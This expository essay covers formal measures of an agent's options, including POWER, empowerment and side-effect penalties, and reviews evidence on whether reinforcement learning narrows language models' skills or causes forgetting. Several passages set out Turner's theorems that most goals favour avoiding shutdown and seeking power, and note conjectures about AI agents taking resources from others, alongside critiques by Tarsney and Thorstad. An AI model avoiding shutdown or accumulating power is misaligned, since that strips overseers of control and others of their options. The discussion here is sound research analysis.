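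Suppose the reward of each end state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and only the end state matters. The highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1). An agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average. Once it has learned to reach the three easy end states, it gets 3/4, and if it knew all five it would get 5/6. Its score rises as it learns, although its position and the rooms stay the same. Its knowledge also affects which room is better for it. A perfect agent has more power in the right room (3/4) than in the left (2/3), but an agent that doesn't know the two hidden actions has more in the left room (2/3) than in the right (1/2).

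### Empowerment and the agent's body

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, start with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they had no plans to open a bottle. Empowerment tries to capture this kind of preparedness without mentioning goals at all:

empowerment(s) = maximum over p(A) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is the agent's next n actions, p(A) is a way of choosing them at random, and S′ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. I is the mutual information between A and S′, in bits, which measures how much one can learn about the reading from the actions. If the world is deterministic, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. In one maze of 100 squares, an agent could stay put or move one square at each step. Over five steps, the empowerment of its position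 ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares).

Empowerment also ignores skill, because the maximum covers every sequence of actions that the agent's body allows, including those the agent would never think of. But it does depend on the agent's body and sensors. Salge and colleagues describe a box in the middle of an open grid. If the agent could push the box but not perceive it, every square had the same empowerment, as if the box weren't there. Adding a sensor for the box's position raised the agent's empowerment near the box, because different pushes now led to different readings. The sensor didn't give the agent any new way to change the world. A box fixed in place lowered the empowerment of nearby squares by blocking the way, whether or not the agent could sense it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines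 empowerment using a matrix that selects which parts of the future state count.

The choice of n also matters. In 100 steps, the agent could reach any of the maze's 100 squares from any other, so every square, whether a dead end or a crossroads, would have the same empowerment of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Turner and colleagues add an example in which empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never converges as n grows.

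Neither measure depends on what the agent has learned. A car has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one, as Abel and colleagues note, even though the driver is no more skilled.

### A world with four outcomes

Suppose an agent starts with two possible actions. One leads to a hub, where it can choose outcome A, B or C, and the other leads straight to outcome D. All moves are one-way, and the agent stays permanently in the outcome it reaches. The four outcomes have independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1. There is no discounting, so the agent's long-run average reward depends only on where it ends up.

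At the start, the agent can choose the best of four outcomes, which is worth 4/5 on average. At the hub, it can choose the best of three, which is worth 3/4 on average. Once it reaches an outcome, it has no choice left and can expect 1/2. An agent heading for A therefore loses 1/20 of a point of POWER on its first move and 1/4 of a point on its second. Its empowerment over two steps also falls, from 2 bits at the start to about 1.58 at the hub and 0 at A.

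An agent that wants only A has lost nothing by its own standard, just as a chess player who cares only about winning loses nothing by giving checkmate.

Suppose the agent has memorised a route to each outcome, such as "hub, then B". Walking to A doesn't erase the other routes, so if we return the agent to the start, it can still reach all four outcomes.

We now add two agents. The first has deleted every route except the one to A. It has no map for working out the others, but it can still learn by trial and error. The second remembers all four routes but can no longer store a new one. To test how well the agents learn, we add a door at the start that leads to a fifth outcome, E, by a route none of them has seen. We then give each agent ten practice runs, which are enough for an agent that can learn. The POWER column describes the world before we add the door.

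| Agent and position | POWER of its state | Outcomes A to D it can reach if returned to the start | Can learn the route to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact agent, at the start | 4/5 | 4 | Yes |
| Intact agent, at the hub | 3/4 | 4 | Yes |
| Intact agent, at A | 1/2 | 4 | Yes |
| Agent that deleted its unused routes, at the start | 4/5 | 1 | Yes |
| Agent that can no longer learn, at the start | 4/5 | 4 | No |

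The intact agent's options shrink as it walks, and nothing else about it changes. The other two agents have lost something important without moving, but their POWER is still the maximum possible in this world. These losses can also occur together. An agent that deleted its spare routes on the way to A would have a POWER of 1/2 and a repertoire of one.

The variant of POWER that takes account of what the agent knows gives the same score to an agent with one skill in an open world and an agent with four skills in a closed world. The first agent, which deleted its routes, will go to A whatever the reward function is, so at the start it can expect 1/2. The second, the intact agent at A, can also expect 1/2.

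### Three tests

We can find out which kind of loss has occurred by returning the agent to the start, giving it an unfamiliar task, or putting a different agent in its place.

We can test the agent's repertoire by returning it to the start, much like setting up the chessboard again. Only the first attempt should count, because the agent that deleted its routes could rediscover the way to B with a little practice. An agent that wants only A will go to A again even if it knows the way to B, so we might have to promise to put it in A if it visits B first.

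We can test which routes the world leaves open by replacing the agent with a different one. When the intact agent is at A and can't get to B, no replacement could get there either. When the agent that deleted its routes can't get from the start to B, a replacement that knows the way can, so the route was open. The replacement should have the same body and sensors, since a longer arm might open a door that was closed to the original agent. The formula for POWER includes an ideal version of this test because it always assumes a perfect replacement.

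When we try real replacements, we learn more from a success than from a failure. In the example with two rooms, a thousand agents could all fail to find the hidden end states, although both were reachable.

An unfamiliar task tests the agent's capacity to learn, though old skills can distort the result, as with the chess player who takes up shogi. If E were behind the hub instead of behind a new door, an agent that had kept only its route to A would have a head start over one that had kept only its route to D, even if they learned equally fast, because it would already know the way to the hub.

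### Why agents often keep or gain options first

The option-loss argument starts from the claim that pursuing a goal removes options. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most goals, the best first move often keeps many options open.

In the four-outcome world, any four different rewards can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is at A, B or C. Going to the hub is therefore best in three-quarters of these permutations. The agent needn't value options for their own sake to go there, because the outcome it wants most is probably reachable from the hub.

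The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. If what the agent can do after the first action includes a relabelled copy of everything it can do after the second, then for every reward function, at least as many permutations of it favour the first action as favour the second. Without discounting, only the states, or cycles of states, in which the agent can settle matter. A shut-down agent is stuck in one state, so if it could otherwise settle in any of several states, most permutations favour avoiding shutdown.

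Turner and Tadepalli strengthen this result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In a toy world with one shutdown state and three other states where the agent can stay, they raise the guaranteed share of permutations that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three-quarters. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying immediately the player's best option.

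These agents eventually give up their options, and each finishes with a POWER of 1/2 whether it wanted A, B or C. Similarly, someone saving for a house keeps her choices open for years, then gives most of them up when she buys it.

Whether an agent can gain options as it moves depends on how far ahead we look. With no discounting and no chance events, POWER never rises from one state to the next, because the agent could already reach anything it can reach from the next state. Turner and colleagues call an action power-seeking if it leads to more POWER than some other action. Going to the hub is power-seeking compared with going to D, since it leads to 3/4 instead of 1/2, but the agent still has less than the 4/5 it started with.

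With heavy discounting, POWER can go up. Suppose that the hub also has a random reward and only the next step counts. The agent's POWER is then 2/3 at the start, where it has two next states to choose from, and 3/4 at the hub, where it has three. Similarly, the saver could always have become rich eventually, but she can do more next week if she has money in the bank. By this measure, pursuing a goal can increase an agent's options for a while, so the option-loss argument may fail even before we consider the agent's skills.

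Seeking POWER isn't always the best move. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one road leads to a junction from which an agent can reach three end states, and another leads to a place from which it can reach only two of them. The junction has more POWER (3/4 versus 2/3), but the other road is better for two-thirds of goals, because the junction is a detour for an agent that wants one of the two shared end states.

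The theorems also concern optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues caution that real tasks are often only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds a different limit for agents that maximise expected utility and whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Such an agent is more likely to choose one situation over another if the first lets it do everything it could do in the second and more. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and always predict which one such an agent is more likely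 to choose.

We can adapt a choice from his proof to our four outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, and each of the other three then has probability 1/3. The second lets it choose a favourite, which has probability 1/2, while each of the others has probability 1/6. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest will take the first option, because it is then certain to avoid the outcome it hates, whereas the second option leaves a 1/6 chance of getting it. An agent that cares about only one outcome will take the second option, because that raises its chance of getting that outcome from 1/3 to 1/2. We can't tell which option random agents will usually choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

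This is a problem for the option-loss argument too. An agent clearly has fewer options when some disappear and none replace them, as in the four-outcome world. But when some disappear and new ones also appear, whether the agent is worse off overall may depend on which goals we consider.

Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly all of his agents would find this attractive, unless they were already doing very well or would lose a lot by seeking it. He therefore expects his results to predict more about agents with a good chance of such power than about agents in a world where many others also hold power.

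Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the way the theorems count options. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, where it only does something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. We can do the same to the four-outcome world by splitting D into ten rooms that differ only in their wallpaper. There are then 13 outcomes, and the best is one of the ten rooms 10/13 of the time, or about 77%, whereas D was best 25% of the time before the split.

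Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems have two replies, and that both weaken their case. If they accept that agents would go to Dreamland, designers could deal with the danger by building Dreamland. If they reply that a sensible agent wouldn't care about the differences between its states, they can no longer predict behaviour by counting states. It does seem unlikely that many agents would care about wallpaper, but then someone has to judge which differences matter to the goals that agents are likely to have, and the theorems give no way to do that. Bits of optimisation have the same weakness, since they go up when we split one fire into nine.

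Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent from the permutations of its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a permutation of his goals, but this doesn't make it likely that he could have ended up with the swapped values. Turner and colleagues concede something similar when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. An agent that finds power useful also may not pursue it by every available means, just as Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it.

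These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as forecasts of what AI systems will do. They don't affect the more modest point that an agent wanting B has to go through the hub, where it still has three outcomes to choose from.

### Whose options are lost

The options discussed so far all belong to the agent pursuing the goal. Some researchers have used similar measures to stop AI systems from causing side effects, where the main concern is everyone else's options.

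One such method is *attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't trying to achieve, and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

penalty for action a = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The designers scale the penalty and subtract it from the agent's ordinary reward. *Relative reachability*, from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, instead measures how much harder each state of the world has become to reach than under a baseline, such as the agent doing nothing, and averages the losses over all states.

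Suppose the agent in the four-outcome world can wait at the start, and the auxiliary goals are "reach A", "reach B", "reach C" and "reach D", each worth 1. The first method gives a penalty of 1 for going to the hub, which makes D unattainable, and a penalty of 3 for going to D, which makes A, B and C unattainable. Relative reachability also counts the start and the hub, for a total of six states. From the hub the agent can no longer reach D or the start, so the penalty is 2/6. From D it can't reach any of the other five states, so the penalty is 5/6. By both measures, going to D is the bigger side effect.

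Attainable utility preservation and relative reachability treat gains differently. Suppose a passer-by offers the agent, only once, a key to a fifth outcome, which is also one of its auxiliary goals. The agent can attain that outcome only if it takes the key. Relative reachability ignores this gain, while attainable utility preservation penalises it as much as an equal loss, which discourages the agent from collecting power.

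In their standard forms, though, both methods measure what the *agent* could do. This often works as a stand-in for other people's options, because a broken vase is broken for everyone. But if a household robot tidies a child's toys onto a high shelf, neither method penalizes it much, because the robot can easily get them down again, even though the child can't reach them. If the robot hands its only key to the owner of the house, the methods may penalize it for losing options that it has given to the person who should have them.

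One remedy is to measure the human's options directly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that empowerment can be a bad way to do this. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three steps. A robot can give her either a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals, or controls that let her achieve any one of them. With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives her eight choices, or 3 bits, per step and 9 bits in total. With the useful controls, she can achieve one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the board, and she would never achieve any of her goals.

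Their alternative is a measure called *individual power*, which Heitzig and Potham devised. For each goal, it takes the probability C that the person would achieve it if she tried, and combines these into a single score:

individual power = log₂ (sum over goals of C^ζ)

The exponent ζ sets how much weight the measure gives to reliable success. Every C is 1 with the useful controls, so the score is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Every C is 0 with the switches, so the score is minus infinity.

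C depends on how the robot expects the person to act, which may be far from optimal. Unlike POWER, individual power can therefore fall because the person has lost a skill. For example, if a man forgets how to work the lift in his building, his chance of reaching the fourth floor falls, even though the lift still works and a neighbour could use it easily.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also describe a control panel that has been rewired so that trying for one goal always produces another. A user who keeps operating it as before never gets what she wants, so her individual power collapses. POWER would stay the same, because a perfect agent would press the other button. The user could do the same once she worked out the new wiring, so how long the loss lasts depends on how well she learns.

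A gain in one agent's power needn't be a loss for anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would go along with whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person's power would depend partly on the others having less. Similarly, Salge and colleagues report that when agents each try to maximise their own empowerment, some situations resemble zero-sum games, while in others every agent ends up with a lot of empowerment.

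Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans could even remove some of an agent's options, because there would be fewer agents to interact with.

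If a paperclip maker bought all the steel in a region, the local car and bridge builders would lose many of their options. The paperclip maker would have more options, because it could use the steel to make cars, bridges or paperclips.

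## Whether training towards a goal removes skills an agent already has

People use "optimisation" both for an agent selecting among states of the world and for a training procedure selecting among possible agents. A paperclip maker that buys up a region's steel changes the region, while its own skills stay as they were. When a developer trains a robot to make paperclips, the training changes the robot itself, perhaps before it has touched any steel.

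Only training directly changes which skills an agent has. Even if training a model on one task damages its other skills, that doesn't show that pursuing one goal damages a finished agent's skills. Similarly, pupils at a school that taught only chess might have poor French, but that wouldn't show that playing chess makes people forget French.

The evidence about training applies to acting only with a further premise, such as that the agent keeps learning while it works. A robot that updated itself after every shift would still be training, and its goal would affect what it practised. But *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes today's models as largely static once deployed, so for these models the evidence concerns the skills they have when they are deployed.

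### Many attempts at the same problem

Much of the evidence comes from large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They usually pick each token at random, according to probabilities they compute, so a model can fail a problem and then solve it on the next try. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Researchers call the model before this training the *base model*.

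They often compare the two models using *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here is how a model with two problems to solve could get better at one attempt and worse at 256:

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
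| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares how models of up to 32 billion parameters perform on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models did better when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, training raised the success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, but lowered the share of those problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

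With that many attempts, a model might get a right answer by luck. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems that the base model could solve. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning. Luck matters less in programming, because a program has to pass all of its tests.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing solutions more likely but did not teach new ones. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the base model could also solve almost every problem the trained model could. By contrast, a model trained by *distillation*, which uses a stronger model's worked solutions, beat its base model however many attempts each had. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that, overall, more questions lost a verified solution during reinforcement learning than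 gained one.

Whether training shrank the model's range of skills depends on how many attempts it gets at each problem. The trained model can do more on its first try, so someone who needs one good answer would choose it, but someone with plenty of computing time to generate many answers and a reliable way to check them might choose the base model.

### Whether reinforcement learning can add skills

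*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, reports gains from longer training. *BroRL* (2025) starts from a later model in the same line, which had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Continuing with 16 attempts per problem barely helped. The maths score was 62.08 after 225 more steps and 62.02 after 535, while the score on a set of reasoning puzzles fell from 62.10 to 61.45. With 512 attempts per problem, the model took about 98 hours to beat the final scores that the 16-attempt run had reached in 134 hours. The plateau therefore came at least partly from how little the model explored. Higher scores don't settle whether training removes skills, though, because a model can also raise its score by solving familiar problems more often.

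*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation consistent with both results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through about 7,500 maths problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds (pass@256) is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still makes the model produce its most common solutions more often. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

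Those averages combine gains and losses. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed all 256 attempts on a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult test sets. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase the number of problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts. It is weaker evidence that the base model couldn't solve those problems at all, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt will still fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

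Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training rarely helps with such problems. A common algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average of 0, and the model learns nothing. (Chen and colleagues avoid this by making the failed answers less likely.) Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered mean pass@256 by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues then ran three rounds in which the model was first trained on a stronger model's solutions to a few problems at the edge of its ability, then with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. Much of this gain may come from the stronger model's solutions, as in distillation.

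*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model might also solve new problems by getting better at skills it already has. If a problem has ten independent steps, a model that gets each step right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If the model improves to 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

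Coverage doesn't have to fall late in training either. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studies agents that use tools. On one type of question, the share they solved within 64 attempts rose from 0.78 to 0.81 over the last 150 of 1,000 training steps.

The dispute has narrowed to how much reinforcement learning can add without outside help. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without outside exploration, reinforcement learning mainly reweights what the base model already contains. Chen and colleagues think it adds more than the averages suggest. There is much less disagreement that standard methods make models more reliable and often make them lose some rare solutions.

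How much ability a model loses depends on the training method. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, the base model's pass@256 on Minerva was 80.9%. It fell to 77.9% after 20 training passes, but only to 79.4% after five. Pass@1 rose from 24.4% to 38.9% after 20 passes and to 36.0% after five. Both runs had the same objective, so the objective alone can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues caution that they used only one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

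### What falling entropy explains

Trained models may lose rare solutions because they put too much probability on their top choice. Researchers track this with the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which is 0 when one token has all the probability.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families, and entropy fell almost to zero each time. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. A simple formula fitted the relationship:

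R = −a e^H + b

R is accuracy on test problems, H is entropy (in natural logarithms instead of bits), and a and b depend on the model and its training data. e^H is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, a model choosing between two tokens would score 0.5. Once it was certain, it would score 0.6 and could not gain more accuracy by lowering its entropy, which would already be zero.

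Entropy falls when training rewards a token that was already likely, and rises when it rewards a rare one. Most rewarded tokens are ones the model already favoured, so entropy usually falls. When Cui and colleagues restrained updates on the small share of tokens that lowered entropy most, their models did better. They do not think the ceiling is intrinsic to reinforcement learning, and they say the formula may not hold for every model or training method.

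Later work suggests that entropy is a poor measure of skill. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a training method that drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the resulting 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of a standard set of maths problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers have improved performance by deliberately lowering entropy. Wu and colleagues found models whose choice of tokens became less certain while their final answers became more uniform.

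*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models' uncertainty (entropy) about the text of prompts fell faster for prompts from their training domain than for others. Entropy measured on the training problems may therefore overstate how much a model has narrowed in other domains.

### A lost skill or a rare one

A model that fails a problem 256 times may have lost the ability to solve it, or may just be very unlikely to succeed on any one attempt. In the example with two problems, the chance of solving B might have dropped to one in 10,000 instead of zero. The model would then solve B within 256 attempts only 2.5% of the time, but within 30,000 attempts about 95% of the time. No number of failures proves that a skill is gone, and after 256 of them a success rate of about 1% per attempt is still plausible.

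In another test, Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, until its entropy matched its base model's. If training had only made the model less random overall, this should have closed the gap in pass@k. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss. The trained model might still have been able to produce the missing solutions, though, since a higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely.

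A researcher can also give the model a finished solution and calculate how likely the model was to write it. *Perplexity* expresses this as an average per token. A model that gives every token in the solution a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Yue and colleagues used perplexity to test whether a trained model's answers were new. On two competition problems, those answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more typical of the base model's own answers.

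To test whether training has removed a skill, one would have the trained model score the base model's solutions to problems the trained model no longer solves. Even a low perplexity would need to be interpreted carefully. A 500-token solution with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁰, but a vast number of rewordings would count as the same solution.

Examining a model's internal representations may also help determine whether training removed a skill. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the distribution of a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. So, at least in arithmetic, training can change what a model writes much more than it changes what the model represents.

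Some apparent losses of skill have little to do with reasoning. In one run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a model's accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box had fallen from 95.2% to 1.0%. Before concluding from such a score that a model has forgotten its maths, one should at least allow longer answers and read a few of them.

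If retraining restores a model's skill after ten examples, while a comparable model that never had the skill needs thousands, much of the skill must have survived. It had still left the model's repertoire, because the model needed retraining to use it again, just as a chess player has lost her old strength if she needs lessons to regain it.

### Forgetting other subjects

Rare solutions to maths problems are a fairly small part of generality. A model would lose more generality if training in maths made it worse at programming or general knowledge. Researchers call severe losses of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*.

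Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and under *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense and programming. They also trained a model that controls a simulated robot to pick up a can, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at the same level of success on the new task.

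Reinforcement learning left the models' existing skills almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar results on the new tasks but caused substantial forgetting, especially in maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss of other skills. This difference is strong evidence against the idea that specialised training must erase other skills.

The difference came from how far training moved the model from its starting point. In a smaller experiment, a network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit that was even if the picture was even, or odd if it was odd, so "2" was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. Suppose that, for this picture, the network starts with 60% on "4", 20% on "2" and 20% on "7". To be right every time, it only has to drop the "7" and rescale the rest to 75% and 25%. That is a move of 0.32 bits in *KL divergence*, a standard way to compare probability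 distributions. If the network instead learns from a teacher that labels every even digit "2", it has to move 2.32 bits to become equally accurate.

Reinforcement learning tends to change the model less than supervised fine-tuning does because the model learns from answers it already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 in the digit experiment, where 1 is a perfect fit, and 0.71 in language models. When they chose the supplied labels to keep the divergence as small as possible, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They don't know why larger changes disrupt old skills, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

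These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues. A model that stays close to its starting point can keep its skill in old subjects while learning few new solutions. Ordinary benchmarks mostly score a model's usual answer, so they could also miss the loss of a solution that the model used to find once in a hundred tries. Penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point doesn't necessarily protect such solutions. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 (the share of problems solved at least once in 128 tries) was much lower than without it.

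### Training on many tasks

Developers train the largest general-purpose models on a wide range of subjects, and their results can rival a specialist's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes models that design new proteins using reasoning and code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets, with successes on all five.

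On a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a required structure, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the standard, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The original RFdiffusion paper reported a 19% success rate in a separate experiment. In a passage quoted by the Japanese news site らぼまる in *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), OpenAI says the models' written reasoning and code suggest that they draw on maths, physics, chemistry and biology. If so, skills from several subjects helped with a task usually given to a specialised model.

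The protein results show that training can build a wide range of skills, but those models were trained on many tasks rather than one narrow goal. The results also don't show which skills the models might have lost. A closer test of the option-loss argument would be to train a copy of GPT-6.2 only on protein design, then check whether it can still translate a contract or debug a website.

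## Whether pursuing a goal reduces the capacity to learn

If a copy of GPT-6.2 trained further on only protein design could no longer translate a contract, it would have lost part of its repertoire. But if it could relearn translation, or learn something new, as quickly as before, its learning capacity would be intact.

Machine-learning researchers call a decline in a network's ability to learn *loss of plasticity*, to distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting. Either can happen without the other. A waiter who has forgotten last night's orders can still learn tonight's, and a retired waiter might remember the 1985 menu but struggle to learn a new one. Abel and colleagues use "plasticity" differently, to mean how much an agent's observations influence its actions.

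Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, measure how well a network can learn a task by the share of its error that a fixed number of training steps removes:

gain after k steps = (error before − error after k steps) ÷ error before

If the error falls from 2 to 0.5, the gain is 75%. Dividing by the starting error makes the comparison fairer to a network that has little error left to remove. Wang and colleagues also prove that inspecting a network can't replace testing whether it learns. They construct one that scores well on several standard internal measures but makes no progress on a particular task, however long it trains. A large enough network with random weights would very probably remove nearly all the error on that task in one step.

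### A claimed proof that optimisation causes forgetting

In *Optimisation Is Not What You Need*, Ibias (2025) claims to prove that any method that learns by adjusting weights to minimise an error must forget old tasks when it learns new ones. Ibias concludes that such methods can't lead to artificial general intelligence.

The paper treats a trained model as a mapping from inputs to answers, which depends on the model's weights. Suppose training on a set of inputs L for one problem produces weights w, and training on a separate set L′ for a different problem produces weights w′. Two of the theorems then matter here:

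- Theorem 1: the two models give the same answers on both L and L′ if and only if w = w′.
- Theorem 3: if a method trains a model on L and then on L′, for a different problem, the model will suffer catastrophic forgetting.

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the weights differ and concludes that the mappings differ. It then concludes that the mappings give different answers to *every* input because they solve different problems. This last step doesn't follow, since two mappings are different even if their answers differ for only one input. For example, doubling and squaring are different rules, but both turn 2 into 4.

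Theorem 3 inherits this mistake and adds another. Its proof correctly infers that the model's weights changed, since training on L′ changed its answers there. It then uses Theorem 1 to infer that the answers on L changed too, because unchanged answers would require unchanged weights. But Theorem 1 applies to models that agree on both L *and* L′, and the model before training disagrees with the model after training on L′.

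A model with two weights is enough to refute Theorem 3. Given two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, it answers w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. We first train it to answer 3 to the input (1, 0), and then 5 to (0, 1).

| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Answer to (1, 0) | Answer to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| After training on (0, 1) | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its input. The first input is 0 in the second round, so w₁ stays at 3 and the model keeps its old answer while learning the new one. This example is consistent with Theorem 1 as worded, because the models before and after the second round give different outputs for (0, 1). But Theorem 1 fails if we add a third weight whose input is 0 in both rounds, because setting that weight to 0 or to 7 gives two different models with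 the same outputs on both training sets.

Some kinds of overlap between tasks do cause forgetting. Suppose the second round instead trains the model to output 5 for (1, 1). Starting from weights of 3 and 0, gradient descent raises both weights by 1 and stops at 4 and 1. This changes the output for (1, 0) from 3 to 4, even though weights of 3 and 2 would have been correct for both inputs.

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when learning a new task makes a model forget an earlier one, for linear models that have more weights than they need and can in principle solve all their tasks at once. After learning two tasks in turn, such a model always remembers the first if every principal angle between the two sets of inputs is 0° or 90°. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at 90°, while (1, 0) and (1, 1) are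 at 45°, the angle that causes the most forgetting when the model sees each task once. Evron and colleagues also construct long sequences of tasks that make a model forget almost everything.

Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) prove in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* that, for the same kind of model, putting the tasks in random order makes average forgetting shrink towards zero as the sequence gets longer, even if no task repeats. Forgetting can also be avoided by restricting the second round to weights that still solve the first task, which would lead to 3 and 2 in the overlapping example. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) describe in *The Ideal Continual Learner* a general framework that avoids catastrophic forgetting by construction.

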